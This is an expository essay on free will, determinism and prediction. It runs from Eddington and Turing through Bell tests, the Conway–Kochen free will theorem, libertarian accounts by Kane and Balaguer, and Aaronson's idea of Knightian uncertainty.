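# Quantum Indeterminism, Free Will and Unpredictability in a Computational Account of the Mind

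## Free will, determinism and prediction

Free will is the capacity to choose one's own actions in whatever sense makes one responsible for them. Philosophers have disputed for more than two thousand years whether a creature made of matter could have it. In *Science and Humanism*, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger (1952) traced the puzzle back to Democritus, who held that the world consists of atoms and empty space. Epicurus, he added, later had the atoms swerve occasionally to leave room for morality. Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms, reopened the question in the 1920s. It gives only probabilities for many events where older physics gave certainties, and several leading physicists wondered whether this made human action less bound by physical law.

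In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recast the question as one about prediction. He asked whether the laws of physics allow a machine that could give the odds of everything a person will do for the rest of her life. A scanner would read her brain and body in as much detail as its engineers wanted, without hurting her or altering what she went on to do. A computer would combine the readings with a record of everything she was about to see and hear, then calculate the odds of each action, such as a 93 per cent chance that she orders tea and a 7 per cent chance that she orders coffee.

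The machine's predictions can be probabilities rather than certainties, but they must be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. The probabilities must also be as sharp as physics permits, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but useless if it only quotes long-run averages for everybody.

### The mind as a computation

On the computational account of mind, thinking is information processing. The brain receives signals, changes its internal state according to definite rules, and produces speech and movement. The material that carries out the rules does not matter, so a silicon machine that went through the corresponding steps would think too.

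In his radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), the mathematician Alan Turing argued that a digital computer can replace any other calculating machine, because a programmer can make it work out what the other machine would do and print the same answers. He concluded that if brains are a sort of machine, a computer with enough storage and speed and the right program will behave like a brain. Turing guessed that it would need at least a hundred times the capacity of the computer at Manchester, and he admitted that nobody knew how to write the program.

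Anyone with a copy of an ordinary program can predict what it will do by running the copy first. If the program also uses a random-number generator, an observer can still predict the probability of each choice. Suppose a program orders tea whenever a quantum device returns a number below 0.93, and coffee otherwise. No observer can know in advance which drink it will order tomorrow. But anyone can read the figure 0.93 in the program's code without disturbing the program, and over a thousand mornings it will order tea about 930 times, give or take eight. If today's drink influences tomorrow's choice, the observer can multiply the probabilities along each branch to get the probability of that whole sequence.

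Aaronson therefore classes such a program as *mechanistic*, because an outside observer could measure it without destroying it and then predict its behavior, either exactly or as accurate probabilities. A brain would not be mechanistic only if an observer could not predict even the probabilities. He suggests this might follow from certain quantum states that he calls freebits.

### Determined, predictable, free

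Determinism is the claim that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2003) gives a rougher version, in which earlier events and conditions, together with the laws, necessitate every event. The classic picture comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1812 imagined an intelligence that could calculate the entire future from its knowledge of every force and position in nature.

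Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a world governed wholly by impersonal laws. They typically ask whether an action came from the person's own reasons, and whether the person would have acted otherwise given different reasons. An action produced by a deterministic brain can meet both conditions. Incompatibilists reply that nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature, and so nobody controls what follows from them (the consequence argument). Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (the term is unrelated to politics here), believe that people are free and that determinism must therefore be false. Others, called hard determinists, accept determinism and conclude that nobody is free.

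On the usual reading of quantum theory, some events happen by chance, so the hard determinist's premise that determinism is true fails. Quantum chance also provides the indeterminism that libertarian free will requires, though this may not be enough to make a choice free. Compatibilists don't need quantum chance because they hold that free will is possible even if determinism is true.

Much confusion comes from treating "undetermined", "unpredictable" and "free" as near-synonyms. Weather can be fully determined and still be unpredictable, because tiny errors in the starting data grow. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a stronger claim, that no intelligence within the world could have the computing power to predict the future of a world remotely like ours. Turing made a similar point about machines in his broadcast, observing that it is easy to build one whose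 behaviour looks quite random to anybody who does not know its construction.

Undetermined events can also be predictable in large numbers. In a 1928 passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Arthur Stanley Eddington*, the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined 500 identical atoms, each four times as likely to drop into one lower state as into another. Nothing distinguishes in advance the atoms that will drop into each state, but about 400 will drop into the likelier one. Insurance companies rely on the same principle to stay solvent.

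Nobody thinks an atom has free will just because its decay is undetermined, and a friend's refusal of a bribe seems no less free when everyone expected it. Schrödinger thought that human willing is often hard to predict from the outside but, from the inside, extremely determined by motives.

Another reason to ask about prediction first is that anyone can make a random history formally deterministic by supposing that a hidden list, written at the beginning of time, contains the result of every future coin toss. If nobody could ever consult the list, supposing it exists makes no difference to any experiment. Whether a harmless scan could yield good odds is a physical question, even for people who disagree about the list.

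### One qubit

The simplest useful example of quantum chance is the *qubit*, a quantum system with two distinguishable states, here labelled 0 and 1, such as an electron's spin. A qubit can also be in a *superposition* of the two states, which physicists describe with a pair of numbers called amplitudes. In this example, the amplitude is 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1.

Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1. The *Born rule* turns amplitudes into probabilities by squaring their sizes, so the probability of 0 is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the probability of 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which add up to 1. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so repeating the measurement gives the same result. The qubit no longer has its original amplitudes, and a single result isn't enough to work them out.

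So far this could be a weighted coin hidden under a cup, but a different measurement reveals the difference. It tests for two other distinguishable states, "plus" and "minus", which are made of equal parts of 0 and 1 with the same sign or with opposite signs. The probability of plus is half the square of the sum of the two amplitudes: 1.4 × 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.98. A coin that is secretly either 0 or 1 would give plus only half the time. Amplitudes can be negative, and they are added before they are squared, so they can reinforce or cancel each other, which physicists call interference.

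| State of the qubit | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of plus | Chance of minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Amplitudes 0.6 and −0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| After complete decoherence | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose an air molecule bounces off a qubit in one direction if the qubit is 0 and in another if it is 1. The molecule now carries a record of the qubit's state, and the two are *entangled*, which means that only the pair has amplitudes. Measurements of the qubit alone no longer show interference. This loss of interference is called *decoherence*. Air and light constantly cause it in large warm objects by striking them, so for most purposes these objects behave like a covered coin, which is already heads or tails before anyone looks.

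A *density matrix* covers all these cases. It is a table of numbers from which a physicist can calculate the probability of every result of any measurement, even when the system's state is only partly known. For the first qubit above, the diagonal entries are 0.36 and 0.64, and the two off-diagonal entries are each 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Complete decoherence changes the off-diagonal entries to zero and leaves the diagonal unchanged. The probability of plus is one half plus the off-diagonal entry, so it falls from 0.98 to 0.50.

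A qubit with a known density matrix is unpredictable in the same way as the tea-ordering program, so it is also mechanistic. Its unpredictability does not settle whether the world is deterministic. Even Eddington conceded that the quantum laws for single atoms do not contradict strict causality but merely leave it out.

### From Eddington to Turing

Eddington lectured in Edinburgh in 1927, the year Werner Heisenberg announced the uncertainty principle, which states that the more accurately an observer knows a particle's position, the less accurately they can know its momentum. In the lectures, Eddington was indifferent to determinism. When he rewrote them for *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), he turned against it and wrote that science had withdrawn "its moral opposition to freewill". He proposed that physics leaves a brain several possible behaviours, and that people call the decision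 between them volition.

Eddington doubted that one wrong quantum jump in one atom of Einstein's brain could have put a flaw in the theory of relativity, given the heat and constant collisions in living tissue. The mind would therefore have to steer large groups of atoms together and "tamper with the odds on atomic behaviour". That is a large assumption, because it requires the Born rule to fail inside people's heads, and Eddington admitted that it meant a real physical difference between conscious and inorganic matter. In 1935 he guessed that the smallest structure in which volition begins contains many billions of atoms, far too many for ordinary quantum uncertainty to give it much latitude. By 1939 he had conceded that whatever is wholly a matter of chance does not depend on volition.

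The American physicist Arthur Compton was more confident. He gave three lectures at Yale in November 1931 and expanded them into *The Freedom of Man* (Davis, 2009). In its opening essay, *Freedom versus Law* (Compton, 1935), he considered a return to strict causality less likely than a failure of the conservation of energy, though he acknowledged that Planck and Einstein disagreed. Compton was also among the first to suggest that the brain might amplify tiny quantum events into large-scale decisions. In a later passage that Aaronson quotes, he held that a person who chooses adds a factor that the physical conditions do not supply, though an outsider sees only physical law at work. If so, the scanner could still give perfectly accurate odds for a person's choices, even if that person had the freedom Compton described.

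In *Light and Life*, a 1932 lecture printed in *Nature* the next year, Niels Bohr (1933) warned against supposing that atoms resemble living things more closely than ordinary physical objects do. He argued that trying to follow the role of single atoms in an animal's organs would kill the animal, so every experiment on a living organism must leave some uncertainty about its physical condition. Schrödinger later applied the argument to human beings, writing that measuring a man's particles well enough to predict his voluntary acts would scatter them so thoroughly that "not even a corpse would be left for burial".

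The scanning question descends directly from Bohr's argument, which challenges the assumption that a person could be scanned "harmlessly". Schrödinger found no faulty step in the argument, but he felt "more convicted by it than convinced" and suspected that it relied entirely on ordinary quantum indeterminacy. The argument also has a gap, because it rules out a complete measurement of a living body, but giving good odds on behaviour may not require one. A gentler scan could record how the nerve cells connect and how strongly each affects the next. If those large-scale facts include everything that matters to behaviour, the scanner doesn't need to measure individual atoms.

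Turing met these ideas as a student. His school friend Christopher Morcom died in February 1930, and in about April 1932 Turing stayed with the Morcom family and wrote a short piece headed "Nature of Spirit". Some accounts call it a letter, but King's College Cambridge's archive record *AMT/C/29* lists it as an essay, and the Old Shirburnian Society's *Alan Turing and the 'Nature of Spirit'* prints it in full. Turing began from the fact that scientific instruments are made of atoms and so cannot reveal the exact state of other atoms. He inferred that human actions are not predestined as eclipses are. This does not follow, since an unknowable state might still fix the future. Turing wrote that the will determines what atoms do in some portion of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the result. Atoms elsewhere have no such amplifier, so he thought they only seem to obey chance.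 His biographer Andrew Hodges, on the web page *Another boy*, traces the idea of quantum physics in the brain to Eddington's 1928 book.

Nineteen years later, in his broadcast of 15 May 1951, Turing no longer appealed to spirit but still cited Eddington. Turing's universality argument works only for machines "whose behaviour is in principle predictable by calculation", and he told listeners that Eddington had denied, on quantum grounds, that brains are such machines. Turing counted the brain's predictability among the assumptions that people could reasonably challenge, but he neither endorsed Eddington's objection nor answered it. In the same talk he said that a computer could properly be called a brain, and that by the end of the century an examiner putting typed questions might find it extremely difficult to tell machine from man.

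The two positions are consistent, because behaving like a brain is easier than predicting a particular one. A machine can converse convincingly without saying what any given person would have said. Turing thought that such a machine must appear to have free will, and suggested that its designers could connect it to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, though he added that this was unnecessary. Using radium also weakens Eddington's objection. If the probabilities governing a brain's behaviour can be known, a computer with a random source can reproduce them, though it cannot predict exactly what that brain will do.

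In March 1954, Turing sent his friend Robin Gandy a postcard with the lines "Science is a differential equation. Religion is a boundary condition." A differential equation describes how a state changes from moment to moment, and a boundary condition supplies the starting state. Aaronson reads the card as an early hint that freedom might lie in the universe's boundary conditions and not in its laws. This reads a lot into a joke between friends, but the distinction is real, because a predictor cannot derive the world's initial state from its laws of motion, whether those laws are deterministic or quantum.

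## What ordinary quantum randomness can add to a choice

In the 1920s Eddington could claim only that quantum laws did not include strict causality. An atom that seemed to decay by chance might still have had a hidden property that fixed when it decayed, and nobody knew of an experiment that could test for one. The physicist John Bell found such an experiment in 1964, when he proved that a broad class of hidden properties would give different measurement results from those quantum mechanics predicts.

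### The CHSH game

The clearest version of Bell's result is a game called CHSH, after the initials of four physicists. Alice and Bob are on the same team. They can agree on any strategy beforehand but can't communicate once a round begins. A referee tosses two fair coins to choose two bits, x and y (each 0 or 1), then sends x to Alice and y to Bob. Each player answers with a bit. If x and y are both 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise they win by giving the same answer.

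Suppose each player carries a card listing an answer to each possible question. To win whenever at least one question is 0, Alice's answer to 0 must match both of Bob's answers, and her answer to 1 must match Bob's answer to 0. All four answers are then the same, so the players lose when both questions are 1. Every pair of cards therefore loses on at least one of the four equally likely combinations, and the best possible score is 3/4, which the players can reach by always answering 0. Picking the cards at random doesn't help, because the average of scores no higher than 3/4 can't be higher than 3/4.

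The players can do better by sharing two entangled photons, in a state where polarising filters at angles differing by θ give matching results with probability cos²θ. Each player sets the angle of their filter according to the question and reports the result as 0 or 1.

| x | y | Alice's angle | Bob's angle | Answers must | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | 22.5° | match | cos² 22.5° ≈ 0.854 |
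| 0 | 1 | 0° | −22.5° | match | cos² 22.5° ≈ 0.854 |
| 1 | 0 | 45° | 22.5° | match | cos² 22.5° ≈ 0.854 |
| 1 | 1 | 45° | −22.5° | differ | 1 − cos² 67.5° ≈ 0.854 |

Alice and Bob can't use the photons to send messages, because each of them sees 0 and 1 equally often whatever the other does. But the photons let them coordinate their answers better than any cards could.

Physicists have played this game many times. In *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem*, Pironio, Acín and colleagues (2009) used two ytterbium ions in vacuum chambers about a metre apart. Over roughly a month they played 3,016 rounds and won 2,418, or 80 per cent. They calculated that devices following local hidden instructions, even with a memory of earlier rounds, would have less than a one in a thousand chance of doing this well.

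The proof that cards can't win more than 3/4 of the time depends on some assumptions, which *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) separates. *Parameter independence* means that Bob's choice of measurement does not affect the odds of Alice's results. *Outcome independence* means that learning Bob's result would not change those odds for someone who already knows the hidden variables. *Measurement independence* means that the hidden variables are not statistically correlated with the choices of measurement. In a deterministic theory, outcome independence holds automatically, because the hidden variables and the choices of measurement already fix every result. A determinist who accepts the experiments must therefore give up one of the other two assumptions or deny that each measurement has a single result.

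### Random bits with a certificate

A high score in the game also limits what anyone could have predicted. Ordinary statistical tests can't do this, because a deterministic program can pass them, and so can a device that a dishonest manufacturer has loaded with numbers copied months earlier. *The Quantum Frontier* (2012) points out that stored numbers would not win the CHSH game, even if they came from a previous Bell test, because the devices must respond to questions that nobody had chosen when the numbers were stored.

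A formula from Pironio and colleagues implies that, if the devices cannot signal to each other and win a fraction w of rounds over a long run, nobody could guess both answers in a round with probability above 5/2 − 2w. At w = 0.75 the limit is 1, so the answers could all have come from a list written in advance. The limit falls to 0.90 at w = 0.80 and to about 0.79 at the quantum maximum. Assuming quantum theory as well gives a tighter limit, which the team used to certify 42 new random bits in their experiment with 99 per cent confidence.

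The method needs random bits to choose the questions, so it expands randomness rather than creating it from nothing. Aaronson mentions a later protocol in which the number of starting bits grows only with the logarithm of the number produced.

*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a public beacon in Boulder, Colorado, that produces certified random numbers by sending entangled photons to two stations 110 metres apart. Light takes about 0.37 microseconds to cross that distance, and each station records its result before light could carry the other's setting to it. Each trial contributes very little unpredictability, so even at 15 million trials a minute the equipment needed nearly eleven seconds on average to gather enough for one 512-bit output. During the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded. The certification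 assumes accurate clocks, secure recorders, no signals faster than light, and settings chosen independently of the devices.

### Keeping determinism, at a price

The best-developed deterministic theory, often called Bohmian mechanics, violates parameter independence. Louis de Broglie proposed it in the 1920s and David Bohm revived it in 1952. Allori and Bricmont (2025) defend it in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*. In this theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave function that never collapses guides their motion. Each particle's velocity depends on where all the others are at that instant. Alice's choice of setting can therefore immediately change what Bob's particle does, however far away it is.

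The theory reproduces the Born rule by assuming that the distribution of the particles' starting positions matches the squared size of the wave function. The equations then preserve this match at all later times. Measuring instruments consist of particles with the same kind of distribution, so no instrument can locate other particles more precisely than that distribution allows. Laplace's imaginary intelligence could still predict the future, but only because it would know the particles' positions without physically interacting with them.

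Bohm's theory is deterministic, but it requires instantaneous influence at a distance. This is hard to reconcile with relativity, in which the time order of distant events depends on the observer. It also adds no predictive power. Aaronson describes the theory as pushing all the randomness back to the beginning of time. If Bohm was right, everything a woman does follows from the initial positions of particles, but the brain scanner would still give exactly the same odds of her ordering tea. Which theory is true should therefore matter a great deal to someone who thinks determinism itself destroys freedom, but not to someone who worries only about being predicted.

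*Superdeterminism* gives up measurement independence. Bell coined the word for restrictions on the experimenters' free will. Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, reports that it is now precisely defined as a property of theories that systematically violate statistical independence. In the CHSH game, for example, the source could use four pairs of cards equally often, each losing on a different combination of questions. If the referee's coins produced the losing combination for the current cards only 14.6 per cent of the time, instead of 25, Alice and Bob would win 85.4 per cent of the rounds. The coins would still look fair to anyone who couldn't see the cards.

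The correlation would have to hold however the referee chose the questions, whether by coins, a computer program or the digits in an old telephone directory. Critics call this a conspiracy and say that allowing it would damage scientific practice. A drug trial, for example, relies on assigning patients to treatments by a lottery that is unrelated to how ill they are. Aaronson objects that once such conspiracies are allowed, determinism is compatible with any discovery. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft accepts such a correlation and hopes that a successor to quantum mechanics will explain it.

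Superdeterminism is still disputed. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) challenges the common belief that it needs finely tuned initial conditions, and distinguishes three forms of it. *The Burden of Fundamentality* (2026) treats it as more a metaphysical proposal than a scientific one. Superdeterminism is logically possible, but a theory of this kind would need to predict something new before its correlations looked like more than a way to protect determinism.

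In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in a separate branch of reality. Reality as a whole evolves deterministically, but an observer in any branch still gets results with the usual odds.

Aaronson thinks physical indeterminism is about as well established as evolution. That seems a little too strong, since Bohm's deterministic theory fits the same data. Unless superdeterminism is true, the experiments do support the conclusion that no list of answers hidden in the particles themselves could have produced the results.

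### What the free will theorem proves

In 2006 the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen gave this subject a more startling form. Conway and Kochen, in *The Free Will Theorem*, announced that if experimenters have even a modicum of free will, then elementary particles have some too. A strengthened version, by Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, rests on three axioms about particles of a type called spin 1:

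- **SPIN:** Measuring the squared spin of such a particle along three perpendicular directions always gives two 1s and one 0, in some order.
- **TWIN:** Physicists can prepare two such particles so that measurements along the same direction give the same answer, even far apart.
- **MIN:** If neither experiment could send light to the other in time, each experimenter can choose a setting freely, and the distant particle's response does not depend on that choice.

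Suppose Alice measures one particle along three perpendicular directions and Bob measures its twin along one direction, chosen from a particular set of 33. Assume, for contradiction, that earlier events and the settings determine both responses. By MIN, the response of Bob's particle depends only on his own direction and the fixed past, so some rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 33 directions. By TWIN, the same rule gives the responses of Alice's particle, so by SPIN it must assign two 1s and one 0 to every perpendicular triple. Kochen and Ernst Specker showed in 1967 that rules of this kind are impossible, and Asher Peres later found the set of 33 directions for which the contradiction appears. The particles' responses are therefore not a function of the past.

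Conway and Kochen call an experimenter's choice free if it is not a function of earlier events, and they conclude that the particle's response is free in the same sense. They suggest that the particles' freedom is the ultimate explanation of human freedom. They also deny that this freedom is mere randomness, arguing that random numbers might as well have been written down in advance, which would make the particles' behaviour a function of the past again.

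In *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009) found a mistake in this last step. There are 40 × 33 = 1,320 possible combinations of settings. A list written in advance would need a separate entry for each combination, and selecting the right entry would require information about both experimenters' choices, which violates MIN. Chance events produced on the spot need no such list. Their counterexample is the ordinary quantum probabilities, which satisfy all three axioms if MIN requires only that a distant choice leave the odds unchanged. Kochen suggested to one of them that MIN should cover the actual result as well as its odds, but they couldn't see what that would mean in a theory based on chance.

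So the theorem excludes deterministic theories that satisfy the axioms, and Goldstein and colleagues point out that this already followed from Bell's work. *Constraints on determinism* (2014), by Eric Cator and Klaas Landsman, identifies a modest improvement in Conway and Kochen's argument, which, unlike Bell's, doesn't use probability theory.

Aaronson proposes renaming Conway and Kochen's free will theorem the "freshly-generated randomness theorem". He observes that dice-throwing machines could replace the experimenters, Alice and Bob, without affecting the proof. Conway and Kochen allow a program with a pseudorandom generator to choose the settings, but they add that someone must still freely choose the generator. In *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022), Kochen gives a newer proof that does not rely on the experimenters' free will.

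Aaronson's reading is better. In the quantum model, each of the three possible responses to Alice's measurement has a probability of exactly one third. A particle can therefore be free in Conway and Kochen's sense and also completely mechanistic, with known probabilities for its responses.

### The luck objection

Even if quantum chance does affect the brain, libertarians face an old dilemma. If earlier events determine an action, the person could not have done anything else, so the action isn't free. If they don't, the action happens by chance, which nobody controls, so it isn't free either. Compatibilists reject the first half of this argument, but libertarians accept it and must find a flaw in the second half, which philosophers call the luck objection.

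Imagine two women, Anna and Beth, on planets that are identical down to the last atom. Each is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees an assault in an alley. They have the same memories, conscience and ambition, and they struggle in the same way over whether to stop. Then Anna stops to help and Beth walks on. Anything in Anna that might explain her decision was also in Beth. The difference between their choices looks like luck, and it seems unfair to praise Anna and blame Beth for that.

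Allori and Bricmont make the same point about laws. If a writer has a 40 per cent chance of typing one sentence and a 60 per cent chance of typing another, the future is open, but the writer doesn't control which sentence appears.

Some libertarians hold that free choices have no causes at all. Others hold that the person, rather than any event in her brain, causes the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* notes that these agent-causal theories face a similar problem about luck. On event-causal accounts, which are the closest to physics, reasons and efforts are brain events that cause the choice without making it inevitable. These accounts differ mainly in where they place chance in the process.

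### Robert Kane: chance within the effort

The philosopher Robert Kane (2009), in *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, starts from ultimate responsibility. To be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must be responsible for anything sufficient to produce it. If her character was sufficient, she must be partly responsible for it through earlier choices. Those choices came from an earlier character, and so on. The regress ends only if some choices had no sufficient cause. Kane calls these *self-forming actions*. They can be rare, and a person can act freely from a settled character she helped to form.

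The businesswoman in the alley is Kane's example. He suggests that her conflict causes chaos in her brain and makes it sensitive to tiny quantum events. In his account, one network of neurons represents her reasons for helping and another her reasons for going on. Each produces noise that obstructs the other, and she chooses when one of them reaches a threshold. Whether neurons amplify quantum events in this way is a question for biology.

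Kane argues that chance of this kind does not cancel responsibility. Suppose a husband swings his arm at a glass table-top, meaning to break it, and whether he hits hard enough depends on undetermined events in his nerves. If the glass breaks, he can't blame chance, because he did what he was trying to do. The businesswoman is trying to do two things at once, and whichever she does, she does on purpose and for reasons she endorses. The indeterminacy is a feature of her effort itself, not something that happens after the effort ends.

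This is a good answer to the charge that undetermined actions are accidents. Kane concedes that indeterminism reduces an agent's control over each of the things she is trying to do, but replies that the resistance comes from her own will. However, the husband had only one aim, and that aim explains why the table broke. Anna and Beth were each trying both to help and to walk on. Their efforts show that each woman's action was her own, but don't explain why Anna helped *rather than* walking on. That contrast matters especially to Kane, because he thinks people make themselves kind or selfish through such choices.

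### Mark Balaguer: chance at the moment of choice

Balaguer, in *Libertarianism*, focuses on *torn decisions*, in which a person has reasons for several options, feels torn about which is best, and decides without resolving the conflict. People make such decisions several times a day, for instance about what to eat for breakfast, and occasionally about larger matters, such as whether to take a job in another city. A torn decision is "wholly undetermined" in Balaguer's sense if the tied options have roughly equal probabilities at the moment of choice and nothing else significantly influences which one the person chooses.

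Balaguer gives the example of Ralph, who is torn between chocolate pie and apple pie and orders chocolate. Ralph chose consciously and on purpose, and his choice came from his reasons. If the choice was also wholly undetermined, then nothing outside his conscious reasons and thought pushed him towards chocolate. Balaguer sums this up as "Ralph did it" and "nothing made him do it", and he thinks the two together give Ralph authorship and control. The indeterminism rules out other causes, such as an unconscious compulsion, that would have settled the matter instead.

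Balaguer considers a version of the luck objection in which God rewinds the universe and replays Ralph's decision 100 times. Ralph orders chocolate about 50 times and apple about 50 times. Balaguer sees no threat in this, because Ralph makes the choice on every replay, and we should expect a man who is torn to vary in his choices.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom raises a further problem, known as the "disappearing agent" objection. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) explains it, once the reasons have left the options tied, the agent seems to contribute nothing more to the result. Balaguer answers that Ralph's decision consists of quantum events in his brain, so when those events settle the matter, Ralph's deciding settles it. Balaguer grants that this may not be the causal control Pereboom wants, but insists that it is a kind of control worth having.

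It is unclear how much this freedom is worth. Ralph's reasons explain why he ordered pie rather than soup. Beyond that, his freedom consists in nothing outside him interfering with an even chance. The account also requires the odds to be roughly equal, so the scanner would easily get them right by reporting 50 per cent for each pie. Balaguer himself considers it an open empirical question whether torn decisions are undetermined, and he thinks intuition is as poor a guide to the answer as it is to the number of planets around Alpha Centauri.

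### Two-stage models: chance before the choice

Chance might instead play a role earlier, by supplying ideas. On a two-stage model, partly random processes bring options and considerations to mind, and the person then selects among them according to her values. Daniel Dennett developed a model of this kind in 1978 and Alfred Mele another in 1995. Balaguer thought the view had serious problems and knew of nobody who had actually endorsed it. Bob Doyle, the founder of Information Philosopher, does advocate it, with the slogan "Our thoughts are free. Our actions are willed" in *Free Will*.

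Suppose a woman has until midnight to answer a job offer. She will accept unless she remembers how much she hated commuting, and there is a 30 per cent chance that she will remember in time. The chance that she accepts is therefore 70 per cent. Chance affects only whether she remembers, and her answer then follows from her values and what she has thought of.

The model deals well with the most disturbing part of the luck objection. If Anna helps and Beth doesn't, different thoughts must have occurred to them. Perhaps Anna realised that she could call the police and still get to her meeting. Each woman's action makes sense given what she thought of.

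Luck still enters, but earlier, because neither woman controlled which thoughts would occur to her. An advocate can reply that people may reject their first ideas and wait for better ones, but whether they do so depends on their values and on what occurs to them. Also, once the options have occurred to someone, only one choice is possible, which won't satisfy a libertarian who wanted the choice itself to be open. A compatibilist can accept the selection stage as it is and see no need for the randomness to be quantum.

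### Replacing the radium

Turing thought that a machine could do without its radium, and Aaronson bases a thought experiment on much the same idea. An intelligent robot gets its random numbers from decaying nuclei. An engineer then replaces the nuclei with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that expands a short starting number, or seed, into a long string that passes for random. Nothing else changes, and Aaronson asks whether the robot has lost its free will.

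Aaronson finds it hard to believe that replacing the nuclei with the generator affects whether the robot is free. The robot weighs its reasons as before, its friends notice no difference, and its choices have the same statistics. He concludes that the robot is as free with the generator as it was with the nuclei, so the nuclei never made it free.

Pseudorandom noise can also replace quantum noise in each of the libertarian models without removing effort, endorsement or good judgement. With pseudorandom noise in her networks, the businesswoman still makes two efforts, overcomes resistance from her own will and endorses what she does. Ralph still feels torn and chooses consciously. The woman with the job offer still remembers the commute about 30 per cent of the time.

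A libertarian can reply that we should compare the histories of the choices, not the behaviour. A perfect forgery may look exactly like the original painting, but its history makes it a forgery. Kane makes a similar point about people, using the societies of *Brave New World* and *Walden Two*. Engineers there have conditioned everyone since birth to want only what they can have, so everyone can do whatever they want. Most people still find this repellent. By Kane's standard, the seed matters in the same way, because together with the rest of the machine it is a sufficient cause of every choice, and the robot had no part in choosing the seed. For Balaguer, a choice that the seed fixed in advance would no longer be wholly undetermined.

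The reply identifies a real physical difference. Anyone with the seed and a copy of the program could work out every future random number, but someone with a copy of the robot's design could not predict the next decay. The difference can also affect behaviour when two separated robots play the CHSH game. Without communicating, robots that share entangled particles can win 85 per cent of the time, while robots with pseudorandom generators can win at most 75 per cent. But a single robot making a choice isn't playing that game, and a pseudorandom generator can match the odds of its choices.

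It is less clear that the difference has anything to do with freedom. *Walden Two* surely repels people partly because somebody planned the inhabitants' desires. If nobody chose the robot's seed, and it came from a stray flicker of heat in a factory years ago, there is no manipulator to resent. The robot has no control over that flicker, but it would have no control over a fresh decay either. The robot could also read out genuine nuclear decays that a laboratory stored on a disk last week. On the libertarian view, it is unfree while it reads the disk and may become free when someone reconnects the live source, though it gains no new power over what it does.

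Kane could accept that result. He wants the future to be open at the moment when people form themselves, and it would not be open if a disk replaced the quantum source. The substitution argument can't refute someone who values openness for its own sake, but it does show that the quantum source adds only openness, and that an outsider could know the odds.

Aaronson argues that if predicting a person's choices exactly would threaten her freedom, then predicting them as accurately as quantum probabilities allow would threaten it just as much. He therefore thinks that Kane and Balaguer are wrong to look for freedom in ordinary quantum randomness, and that only Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can assign probabilities, could make a difference.

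## Unpredictability that no probability can describe

The word "Knightian" comes from the economist Frank Knight, who tried to explain in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) why firms make profits when perfect competition should push prices down to costs. His answer depended on distinguishing two meanings of "risk". A shipping company that knows how many of its ships sink in an average year can treat the losses as a regular expense, so they don't upset its plans or explain its profits. Knight wrote that a measurable risk like this is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". He reserved the word "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure the odds, such as whether a wholly new product will sell.

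Aaronson contrasts two questions. Will the last digit of the Dow Jones average be even three weeks from today? Will humans make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years? Almost any reasonable person would say the probability of the first is 50 per cent. Reasonable people give very different probabilities for the second, and have no agreed way to settle on one.

He also gives an example from programming. Suppose a program crashes only when its random-number generator returns 3456. If the generator picks evenly from 10,000 numbers, about one run in 10,000 will crash, and the user can run the program again. Now suppose it crashes only when the user types 3456. The programmer can't work out how often this will happen, because 3456 may be the only number a particular customer ever needs to enter, in which case running the program again won't help.

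Computer scientists are used to distinguishing this kind of unpredictability from randomness. They call a machine "nondeterministic" if its rules allow several next steps and attach no probabilities to them. Aaronson remarks on his blog that computer scientists only need to hear the word "nondeterministic" to understand how something could be neither deterministic nor probabilistic, while physicists often need a long explanation.

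The old dilemma about free will rests on the assumption that an undetermined choice must be random. The distinction allows for another possibility, that a choice could be undetermined without having odds that anyone could know, though this does not settle whether such a choice would be any freer.

### Sets of probabilities

A set of probabilities can express this kind of ignorance, which a single probability can't. A bank might judge only that the probability of a homeowner defaulting on a mortgage is between 0.1 and 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions but disagree with one another. It gives the example of two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and the other, which may be biased, has never been tossed. Someone who must give a single probability of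 heads will say 0.5 for both. With sets, they can give just 0.5 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second.

Aaronson argues that such a set should have no gaps. Suppose a bit comes either from a process that gives 1 with probability 0.1 or from one that gives 1 with probability 0.5. A fair coin toss might have decided which process was used, which would make the probability 0.3. A weighted coin could produce any other value between 0.1 and 0.5. With more than two outcomes, the set must likewise be *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it.

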